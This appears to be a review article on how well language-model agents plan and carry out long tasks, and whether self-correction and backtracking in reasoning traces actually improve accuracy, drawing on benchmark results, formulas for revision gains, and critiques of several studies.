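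GPT-5 wrote a correct complete plan in 74.5% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 71.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 64.1% and GPT-4o in 19.5%. All 12 models did better when choosing the next actions, but the difference between the two tasks was much smaller for the strongest models. GPT-5 scored 77.4% on next actions and GPT-4o 57.6%. Newer models have therefore improved most at planning far ahead without feedback.

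The benchmark also sorts mistakes into six types, and one answer can contain several. These are the rates for GPT-5:

| Type of error | Complete plans | Next actions |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the goal | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Leaving out part of the task, or stopping early | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Breaking an instruction or constraint | 16.4% | 5.9% |
| Faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite | 6.3% | 16.3% |
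| Misunderstanding a tool | 2.3% | 8.2% |
| Inventing facts or results | 3.8% | 0.0% |

GPT-5's most common error in complete plans was losing track of a constraint. Adding two to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones also reduced its rate of correct complete plans from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its rate of correct next actions fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%. A designer can reduce this problem by offering fewer tools.

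Models still had trouble with impossible tasks, especially when nothing in the request revealed the problem. GPT-5 refused 80% of tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those with missing information. When researchers removed a necessary tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of tasks.

These scores are less certain than those from a validator. A language model judged the plans against reference solutions, and another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, helped write the cases. The tested models are also about a year old or more.

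Sun and colleagues then tested whether better plans lead to better results, running three models on 400 tasks in two simulated environments. On one of them, τ²-bench, GPT-4o earned an average reward of 0.54 when it acted without a plan and 0.56 when it planned first. When Gemini 3 Pro criticised the plans and GPT-4o revised them, the share judged correct rose from 35.0% to 65.5%. The reward rose only to 0.63, as GPT-4o still had to carry out the plans.

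### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning because it supplies the plan as a series of words. They gave the model a dictionary that assigns a number to each of many common words. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total after those two words is −18.

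The first tests used models that answered immediately, without a reasoning trace. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by the fifteenth turn, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having answered every turn correctly. With a constant success rate of 99% per turn, that chance would not drop below 50% until the 69th turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although even the smaller ones could do each addition.

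Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, so length alone does not explain the decline. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but they also did worse when the history contained errors.

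This is better evidence than Rahman and colleagues' software runs that earlier errors cause later ones, because the next addition is equally hard whatever the history contains. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

The effect was largely absent in reasoning models. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. Or each turn may start afresh because the system deletes their earlier reasoning traces. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

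Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120.

Models without reasoning did considerably better when shown only the most recent turns. This works because the running total contains everything the model needs. But an agent repairing software may need a test result from fifty steps earlier, so its designer can't simply delete old turns.

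The task is artificial, since a one-line program could add the numbers. To see whether the effect also occurs in realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agents from three other benchmarks. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked similar, such as when the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable which step in a run was wrong. Failed runs also contain both planning and execution faults. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the first fault arose during planning in 24 and while the agent was carrying out an operation in 34.

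### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that carries out a very long plan without a mistake. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes.

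The system, called MAKER, makes a new model call for every move. The prompt contains the solution strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the harness passes to the next call. No prompt includes the long history that made the models tested by Sinha and colleagues less accurate.

The harness also takes a vote on every move. It keeps collecting answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of completing *s* moves is at least

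(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

This formula assumes the worst case, in which all wrong answers agree. With *p* = 0.99 and a required lead of three votes, the chance of finishing the whole puzzle is about 34%. A lead of four raises it to about 99%. The number of votes needed per move grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so doubling the number of moves adds few votes to each one.

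Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model without extended reasoning, and required an answer to lead by three votes before it was accepted. The harness discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from muddled reasoning and tended to be wrong on the same moves. The system solved the puzzle without error, though one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

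The whole system achieved this result. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into moves, and the harness tracked the position and chose between answers. The model only had to apply a written rule to one position at a time. Meyerson and colleagues also distinguish executing instructions from having the insight to devise them, and they tested only execution.

The method also depends on each position in the puzzle having one correct next move under the strategy, so that correct answers match exactly and their votes add up. Many agent tasks lack this feature. Two programmers could repair the billing program with different but equally good edits, which would count as competing answers in a simple vote. If the model usually wrongly identified the discount rate as the cause, voting would make the agent choose that explanation more consistently.

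## Experiments that ask a model to correct its own answer

Researchers have shown a model its own answer and asked it to look for errors. In the standard experiment, which uses the full form of post-hoc correction, the model answers, critiques its answer and then revises it. Some versions skip the critique. The experimenter compares the accuracy of the first and last answers.

### The first positive reports

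*Self-Refine* (2023) is an early version of the generator-evaluator loop, with one model in both roles. It needs no training, only separate prompts for the first output, the feedback and the revision. In one example, after a user mentions an interest in table tennis, the model generates feedback that its first reply contains no information about the game, then writes a more engaging reply.

*Reflexion* (2023) applied the idea to agents. After an attempt, the environment returns a score or reports success or failure. The agent turns this feedback into a written summary, which goes into its prompt for the next attempt. Success rose by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds in AlfWorld, a simulated household. The gains were 20% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and up to 11% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks.

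Much of this evidence is about correction with outside feedback rather than intrinsic self-correction. According to Kamoi and colleagues, the feedback in two of *Reflexion*'s three kinds of task came from the game or from running the code, and an agent in real use would also have that feedback. In the third, HotpotQA, the feedback came from the correct answers.

These reports, and the criticism that followed in 2023 and 2024, concern older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which did not write a long reasoning trace before answering. The criticism still matters because newer experiments can repeat the same mistakes.

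### Flaws in the early evidence

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* repeated earlier experiments with and without access to the correct answers. With access, the experimenters stopped the correction loop as soon as the model's answer was right. Without it, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent after up to two rounds of correction. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

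| Model and test | First answer | Experimenter stops at a right answer | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The gains disappeared when the model had to decide for itself whether to revise its answer. The large gain on CommonSenseQA probably wasn't evidence of self-correction, because random guessing would have produced a similar one. Each question has five options, so after a wrong answer, two random guesses among the remaining four would find the right one half the time. This would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

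GPT-4 answered only 100 or 200 questions per test, so its smaller declines could be due to chance. The wording of the request also affected accuracy, though none of the wordings the researchers tried improved it. When they simply asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its score on GSM8K fell by half a point, or one question.

The researchers also found that some studies had compared methods that used different numbers of model calls. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. Debate improved on a single answer from GPT-3.5, but it was less accurate than voting with the same number of responses. On GSM8K, a debate that used nine responses per problem scored 83.0%, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

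In other cases, the first prompt was weaker than the later ones. On a constrained writing task, *Self-Refine* reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%, but its feedback prompt described the task more fully than its first prompt did. When the first prompt included the fuller instructions, the first answer scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

Kamoi and colleagues argue that, as a general rule, a test of self-correction must start from the best answer the model could have given with the same information. Letting a model use a search engine only to check its answer is unfair, because it could have searched before answering. Running a program to find its errors is fair, because the model has to write the program first.

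By this standard, they found no reliable evidence up to May 2024 that prompting alone enabled models to correct themselves in general tasks. Prompting alone did work in some tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers have several parts that the model can check separately. Models also corrected themselves successfully when they had reliable external feedback or had been fine-tuned on large amounts of data.

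### Finding an error and fixing it

A revision can fail because the model doesn't find the error or because it can't correct it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and correcting errors separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of problem, such as sorting words. For four kinds of problem, people marked the first wrong step in each solution, and for the fifth, a program did. The annotators had no special expertise but agreed with one another almost perfectly.

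Models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, judged 52.9% of the solutions correctly when it went one step at a time, and 39.8% when it read the whole solution at once. To be correct, a model had to name the first wrong step, or report that there was none if the solution had no mistakes.

To test whether PaLM 2 could repair its wrong answers, the researchers told it where its first error was. The model kept everything before that step, wrote a different step and continued from there. Depending on the task, this repaired 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the model returned to a random step. Knowing the location helped, but most of the wrong answers in every task stayed wrong.

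von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave the error-finding test to newer models. These are some of their results, in percent, with two versions of a Qwen3 model that has 30 billion parameters:

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3, ordinary | Qwen3, reasoning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
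| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking objects that change places | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found far more errors than GPT-4 in every task. Training to reason only partly explains this, because the non-reasoning Qwen3 model was almost as good as the reasoning version at arithmetic and at tracking objects. This training also did not help every model, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces did worse than GPT-4 at logical deduction and word sorting.

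### The arithmetic of revision

Better error-finding may still not raise accuracy, because a model that reviews whole answers can spoil right ones, just as an agent can spoil correct steps. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *c* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *w* the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision then changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, repairs 15% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. It gains 0.20 × 0.15, or three percentage points, and loses 0.80 × 0.05, or four. Accuracy falls by one point even though the model is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Revision helps only if

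*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

When 80% of a model's first answers are right, revision raises its score only if *c*, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is more than 4 times *w*, the share of right answers it makes wrong. When 95% are right, *c* must be more than 19 times *w*. The model's judgement therefore has to be more reliable when its first answers are better. If experimenters stop the loop at a right answer, *w* is zero, so any correction raises the score.

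In Tyen and colleagues' example from an object-tracking task, PaLM 2 was told where its error was. It corrected 43.92% of its wrong answers and changed 6.67% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, and one with 99% would fall to 92.8%. The 92.8% is probably too low. The 6.67% rate is based on three of 45 right answers, and the procedure changed right answers only if PaLM 2 had reached them through a faulty step. A model with 99% accuracy would probably have fewer such answers.

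*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) uses the same two quantities to compare models. Its "confidence level" is 1 − *w*, and its "critique score" is *c*. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the calculation to repeated revision by assuming that both rates stay the same from round to round. Accuracy then approaches

*c*/(*c* + *w*)

wherever it starts. In the example this limit is 75%. A model that begins at 80% drops to 79.0% and then 78.2%, while one that begins at 60% rises to 63.0% and then 65.4%. More rounds of review therefore can't rescue a model that spoils too many right answers.

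### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error in its answer may be unable to recognise it, or may not look for it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues.

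Tsui ran the test on fourteen open models without reasoning training. The table shows their average accuracy in percent. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the inserted error.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| 1,313 school mathematics problems | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
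| 448 harder problems with errors from real model solutions | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Self-Correction Bench tests whether models correct an error in their own reply as reliably as they correct the same error in a user's message. Its "blind spot" rate measures the gap and would be zero if models handled both equally well. The rate averaged 64.5% across the tested models, and appending "Wait" to the model's reply reduced it by 89.3%. The models were therefore able to fix many of the errors that they normally left in their own replies.

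The two versions differ in who seems to have made the error, and also in whether the model is expected to continue, since a user's message calls for a response but a model that appears to have just given its answer can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences. Because every question comes with an error, the test also measures only how often a model corrects a wrong answer. It doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one, which is the *w* in the revision formula.

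The 64.5% figure is also not an estimate of how often models miss their mistakes in normal use, as Tsui points out. Small models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors from their own earlier solutions when those errors appeared in a user's message. They might have been unable to recognise the other errors no matter where they appeared.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several standard collections of example answers, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", which often introduce a correction. The typical example in OpenThoughts3, a collection of traces from reasoning models, contains 170 such words. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%, but some of this reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting users' errors. On school mathematics, its accuracy rose from 1.9%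 to 36.3% when the error was in its own reply and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message.

Tsui also compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, between the two versions of the test. Shifting them towards the pattern for a user's error raised the Llama model's accuracy on errors in its own reply from 1.9% to 31.4%. A random shift of the same size raised it to only 2.8%. "Wait" barely changed the activations in this direction, so it probably works another way.

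In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, proposed a mathematical explanation. They represent the effect of a small disturbance on the model's later internal states by a matrix with spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue. Some disturbances grow if ρ is above 1, and all eventually die out if it is below 1. They argue that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction when the relative size of the disturbance it causes exceeds

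(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

This threshold is zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1, so any word should work in a model with the blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in that range and write that reinforcement learning must first lower ρ. But "Wait" worked in Tsui's models without additional training. Petrova and Vejsiu's calculation for "Wait" also assumes ρ is 0.95, but their theory predicts no blind spot at that value. Their proof of the threshold has an error too, because they derive that the disturbance must be *smaller* than the threshold and then conclude that it must be larger.

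The theory also relies on a difference between errors a model generates and errors it reads. In Tsui's main test, the experimenter supplied both kinds of error. Petrova and Vejsiu report ρ above 1 for two ordinary models and below 1 for two reasoning models, but four models are too few to support the explanation.

### Errors inserted into unfinished reasoning

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about ordinary models. They let each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert an error, and then let the original model continue. In one problem, overtime paid 1.2 times the normal rate. The altered solution used 1.5, and Llama 3.3 70B identified the conflict with the problem and corrected the rate.

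The table shows how many problems models solved, in percent, with and without an error in their own partial solution. MATH-500 contains competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K, undisturbed | GSM8K, with error | MATH-500, undisturbed | MATH-500, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
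| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

Silver and colleagues emphasise that ordinary models sometimes recovered from errors without prompting, while Tsui emphasises how often they didn't, but their results are closer than their conclusions. In Silver and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 70B kept 45% of its usual accuracy on GSM8K after an error was inserted. In Tsui's test on problems from the same source, the model was 31% as accurate when the errors were in its own reply as when they were in a user's message.

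These percentages have different baselines. Silver and colleagues measure the total damage from an error by comparing each model with its own undisturbed work. They didn't test the same error in a user's message, so they can't tell whether a model that failed to recover would have recognised the error there. Their models also had to continue from partway through a solution, whereas in Tsui's simplest questions the model had already given its answer.

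Reasoning models did much better in both studies. Tsui found that their blind spot was small or negative, meaning that some corrected their own errors more often than a user's. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after 4.5% of errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and switching thinking on instead raised it to 89.4%. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that earlier mistakes in a conversation had little effect on reasoning models.

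von Recum and colleagues ran a larger test on nine open reasoning models. They altered one step in a model's trace, for example by adding a wrong deduction, an invented fact or an unrelated passage from Wikipedia, and let the model continue eight times. In most cases, nearly all problems still had a majority of right answers. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, with some reasoning between them. The smallest model recovered least often.

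The test used only problems that all nine models had already solved. This makes it easier to attribute failures to the inserted step, but it excludes the harder problems on which models make most of their own mistakes. An inserted error may also be easier to notice than one that follows from the model's reasoning, as Silver and colleagues warn about their own experiment.

For seven of the nine models, an inserted error also made the rest of the reasoning 9% to 20% longer. The models often expressed doubt just after the error. When the researchers rewrote the earlier reasoning in a more assertive style, while trying to keep its content the same, the models expressed doubt less often and their accuracy fell.

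Adding "Wait" after an alteration usually raised the share of logic problems with a majority of correct answers by no more than three percentage points, but the gain was 7 to 21 points when the altered text began an unrelated topic. After a harmless step from another model, "Wait" changed this share by less than one point, so it did not noticeably harm sound reasoning, at least in these reasoning models.

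### Reviewing finished answers in 2026

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues reused the original design with five newer models. Each model reviewed its own answers without tools or outside feedback. Pooled across the models, scores improved on every test.

The gains were largest on satisfiability problems, in which a model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them takes a single pass through the formula. Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 75.6% to 93.6%.

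The researchers published the share of all questions on which the model's answer changed from wrong to right, and the share on which it changed from right to wrong. Converting these shares into *c* and *w* shows why the results vary. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) tests expert knowledge. The rows for both benchmarks cover only multiple-choice questions.

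| Model and test | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*w*) | *c*/*w* | Ratio needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, satisfiability | 34.6% | 49.7% | 6.1% | 8.2 | 0.5 | +30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 0.52 | 0.54 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 39.0% | 11.5% | 8.3% | 1.4 | 0.6 | +3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 16.0% | 27.3% | 0.59 | 0.52 | +1.2 |
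| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 7.2 | 5.3 | +1.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained slightly on HLE even though it was more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. It started with so many wrong answers that it still corrected more than it spoiled. To gain on BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro needed a much higher ratio of correction rate to spoiling rate, which it reached by keeping nearly all of its right answers. Its gain was small enough to be due to chance.

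Results within BBEH also depended on the task. Averaged over the models, revision raised accuracy by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about matching people to attributes, but lowered it by 4.3 points on film recommendations. Gains tended to be larger on tasks whose answers two language models rated as easier to verify. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell.

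Some of the old flaws may have inflated these gains. For BBEH questions without answer options, Stav and colleagues first prompt the model for only a short answer, then prompt it to examine the logic when it critiques that answer. The improvement on these questions could come from reasoning that the model would have done the first time with a better prompt. Stav and colleagues checked that the later prompts added no new information about the task, but the prompts still differ in how much reasoning they encourage. They also didn't compare revision with a vote among the same number of independent answers.

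Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in the study, is about a year old, so the results don't cover the models OpenAI and Anthropic released in November 2026. Gemini 3 Pro mostly gained less than the weaker models did. Stav and colleagues suggest that it had less room to improve, or that it already corrects itself while reasoning. If it does already correct itself, many of its corrections happen in the reasoning trace, before there is a first answer to review.

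## Backtracking in written reasoning and whether it helps

A model that corrects itself before answering often marks the change in its reasoning trace with a word such as "Wait". Such passages drew wide attention in 2025, when DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in the traces of its model R1-Zero. Researchers now count these passages and compare the counts with accuracy, but different counting methods can give very different totals for the same trace.

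### Ways of counting

The following invented trace shows an attempt at Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. The numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the target is 20.

> 8 × 3 = 24, which leaves 2 and 5. 24 − 5 = 19, and 19 + 2 = 21. 24 − 2 = 22, and 22 − 5 = 17. Wait, starting from 24 isn't working. 8 + 5 = 13, 13 − 3 = 10, and 10 × 2 = 20. Wait, does that use every number once? 8, 5, 3 and 2, yes. The answer is (8 + 5 − 3) × 2.

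At the first "Wait", the model gives up on 24 and starts again. At the second, it only checks its answer. It also backtracks once without a marker, when it drops 21 and returns to 24 to try a different subtraction. Counting "Wait" would give the correct total of two reversals, but only because it wrongly includes the check and omits the unmarked reversal.

*The First Impression Problem* (2025) counts reflections in English by looking for the words "Wait" and "But", although "But" also introduces ordinary contrasts that change nothing. Its list for Chinese has five expressions, including one that means "that's not right", so the English and Chinese counts don't measure quite the same thing.

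Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a stricter list in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*. They search for 13 patterns of corrective language, such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake", and ignore "Hmm" and "Actually". This excludes many harmless checks, but it could also miss both reversals in the Countdown trace, because neither uses a standard phrase. Another pattern, "Let me recalculate", can introduce a calculation that gives the same result as before.

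A classifier can use the meaning of a passage as well as its wording. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) split traces into steps, used a language model to label each step as reflection or ordinary reasoning, and then used the same model to judge whether each reflection affirmed the reasoning before it. This method could recognise the second "Wait" as a check, but the result depends on where each step begins and ends. If the whole Countdown trace counted as one step, a single label would have to cover two reversals and a check.

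Woodward and colleagues had this problem when they used a language model to find errors in traces. A logical step often covered several lines, and some lines contained several steps. Giving the model the whole trace also failed when traces exceeded 10,000 tokens, because it often attributed a wrong answer to reasoning already abandoned in the trace.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tracks the answers in a trace instead of judging its wording. A language model marks each place where the trace proposes an answer, and a program checks whether it is right. The text between two proposed answers counts as a reflection. A reflection is corrective if a wrong answer becomes right, and confirmatory if the answer stays the same. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of the 426 proposed answers they checked. In the Countdown trace, however, the model proposes its first answer only when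 it reaches 20, so this method would count one confirmatory reflection and neither of the reversals.

### Why backtracking goes with wrong answers

Woodward and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 80 problems in quantum field theory. The model attempted each problem 100 times, writing each answer as a short program that the researchers tested automatically. Before any training on physics, its correct attempts averaged 12.9 backtracks, compared with 31.4 for its incorrect attempts.

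This doesn't show that backtracking is harmful, because hard problems cause both more backtracking and more errors. In the invented example below, answers with backtracking are more accurate than answers without it on both easy and hard problems, yet much less accurate overall.

| Problems | Right with backtracking | Right without backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
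| Hard | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All | 43 of 100 (43%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

Comparing attempts at the same problem would remove this effect, but an attempt that starts badly still has more to correct. The physics model's incorrect attempts also contained more backtracks because they were longer, averaging 9,406 tokens against 3,594 for correct ones. Dividing the backtracks by these lengths gives similar rates, 3.3 per 1,000 tokens in incorrect attempts and 3.6 in correct ones.

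### What training changed in the physics model

Woodward and colleagues then trained two versions of the model on similar problems, one by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, and the other by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| | Before physics training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
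| Backtracks per attempt | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Backtracks per correct attempt | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Backtracks per incorrect attempt | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |
| Tokens per attempt | 7,148 | 7,136 | 8,361 |

Reinforcement learning barely changed the total amount of backtracking, but more of it occurred in successful attempts. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the model shifted its backtracking to problems it could solve.

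Part of this shift could occur without any change in how the model backtracks. After training, it solved problems it used to fail, and it may already have been backtracking a lot on those problems. Suppose the newly successful attempts had 31.4 backtracks each, the old average for failures, and nothing else changed. The average for correct attempts would then rise from 12.9 to 17.9, about two-thirds of the reported increase. To measure how much the model's behaviour changed, the researchers would need to compare its attempts at the same problems before and after training.

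Supervised fine-tuning reduced backtracking in both correct and incorrect attempts, even though the traces became longer. Woodward and colleagues suggest that the model imitated its teacher's long-winded style. It may also have picked up the teacher's vocabulary, in which case some reversals would no longer match the 13 patterns. The researchers checked the patterns by reading more than 400 traces from "both models", but they compare three models, so it is unclear whether they read any traces from the fine-tuned one.

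The fine-tuned version was the most accurate on these problems and had the fewest counted backtracks. The version trained with reinforcement learning did better on problems adapted from textbooks and lecture notes, answering 14.4% correctly against the fine-tuned version's 10.1%. The two versions differ in too many ways to attribute either result to backtracking.

### Reflection that confirms the first answer

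Kang and colleagues applied their method to eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They collected 3,427 traces from each model. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first proposed answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

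These percentages understate how useful reflection is, because most first answers were already right. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that further reasoning corrects. Kang and colleagues' test of early stopping allows a rough estimate. When they stopped Qwen3-8B at its first proposed answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Further reasoning therefore added 3.8 points, about a fifth of the 19.1% of problems the model would otherwise have got wrong.

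The same calculation gives more than half on the easier MATH-500 problems and about a sixth on AIME 2025, a hard competition for school students. These shares may be somewhat too high, since the small model that detected the first answer could have stopped some traces too early.

Confirming an answer also takes compute. In another version of the test, a second small model read each problem and predicted whether reflection would correct anything. If not, the harness stopped at the first answer. Otherwise, it allowed up to three. This reduced token use by 24.5% and accuracy by 2.9 points.

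Kang and colleagues also found that models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. This seems to contradict the physics results because the two studies measure different parts of the trace. On hard problems, models work longer before proposing any answer, and Kang and colleagues do not count backtracking before that point.

The same gap affects their finding about reinforcement learning. They tested two models before and after this training, and nearly all the improvement was in first answers, whose accuracy rose 4.6 points in one model and 7.7 in the other. The gain from reflecting after the first answer grew by at most 0.3 points. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to avoid mistakes or to correct them before proposing an answer. Either would raise the accuracy of first answers.

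### One long search or many short attempts

An experiment can avoid the confounding by training some models to backtrack and others not to. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) did this with Countdown and Sudoku in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained very small models from scratch on only the game, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku.

The backtracking models learned from records of depth-first search, including all the dead ends. This method follows one line of moves and, if it fails, returns to the last point with an untried option. The direct models learned from only the correct solutions in the same records. At test time, a backtracking model wrote one long search, while a direct model made many short, independent attempts and passed if any was right.

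The researchers compared the two using equal amounts of compute rather than equal numbers of tokens. The model processes all the earlier tokens to generate each new one, so part of the computation grows with the square of a trace's length. By their formula, one Countdown trace of 4,096 tokens takes about a third more compute than four traces of 1,024 tokens.

At equal cost, the direct model solved more Countdown puzzles and the backtracking model solved more Sudokus. Qin and colleagues offer several reasons:

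- **Depth of the search.** A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes only three operations, so a new attempt loses little work. A hard Sudoku leaves 50 to 60 cells to fill, and one wrong digit can ruin a whole attempt. Qin and colleagues tested this by joining two Countdown puzzles into one. The direct model's lead shrank and sometimes reversed. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, the backtracking model's lead shrank for the 38-million-parameter models, but the results for a smaller pair were unclear.
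- **Copied search habits.** The Countdown backtracking model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the search program it imitated. The direct model never saw those searches and solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts.
- **Unnecessary writing.** Qin and colleagues trained another backtracking model on records that skipped one intermediate step. It solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, compared with 102 for the original, and roughly matched the direct model. The original had been writing out steps that a model could do internally.

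The quality of the example searches also differed between the games. Depth-first search solved only 57% of the Countdown training puzzles but 98% of the Sudokus. Larger models did not get better at Countdown by imitating it, though they did at Sudoku. The Countdown result therefore partly reflects the use of a mediocre search method. After further training with reinforcement learning, the Countdown backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, more than the program it had learned from.

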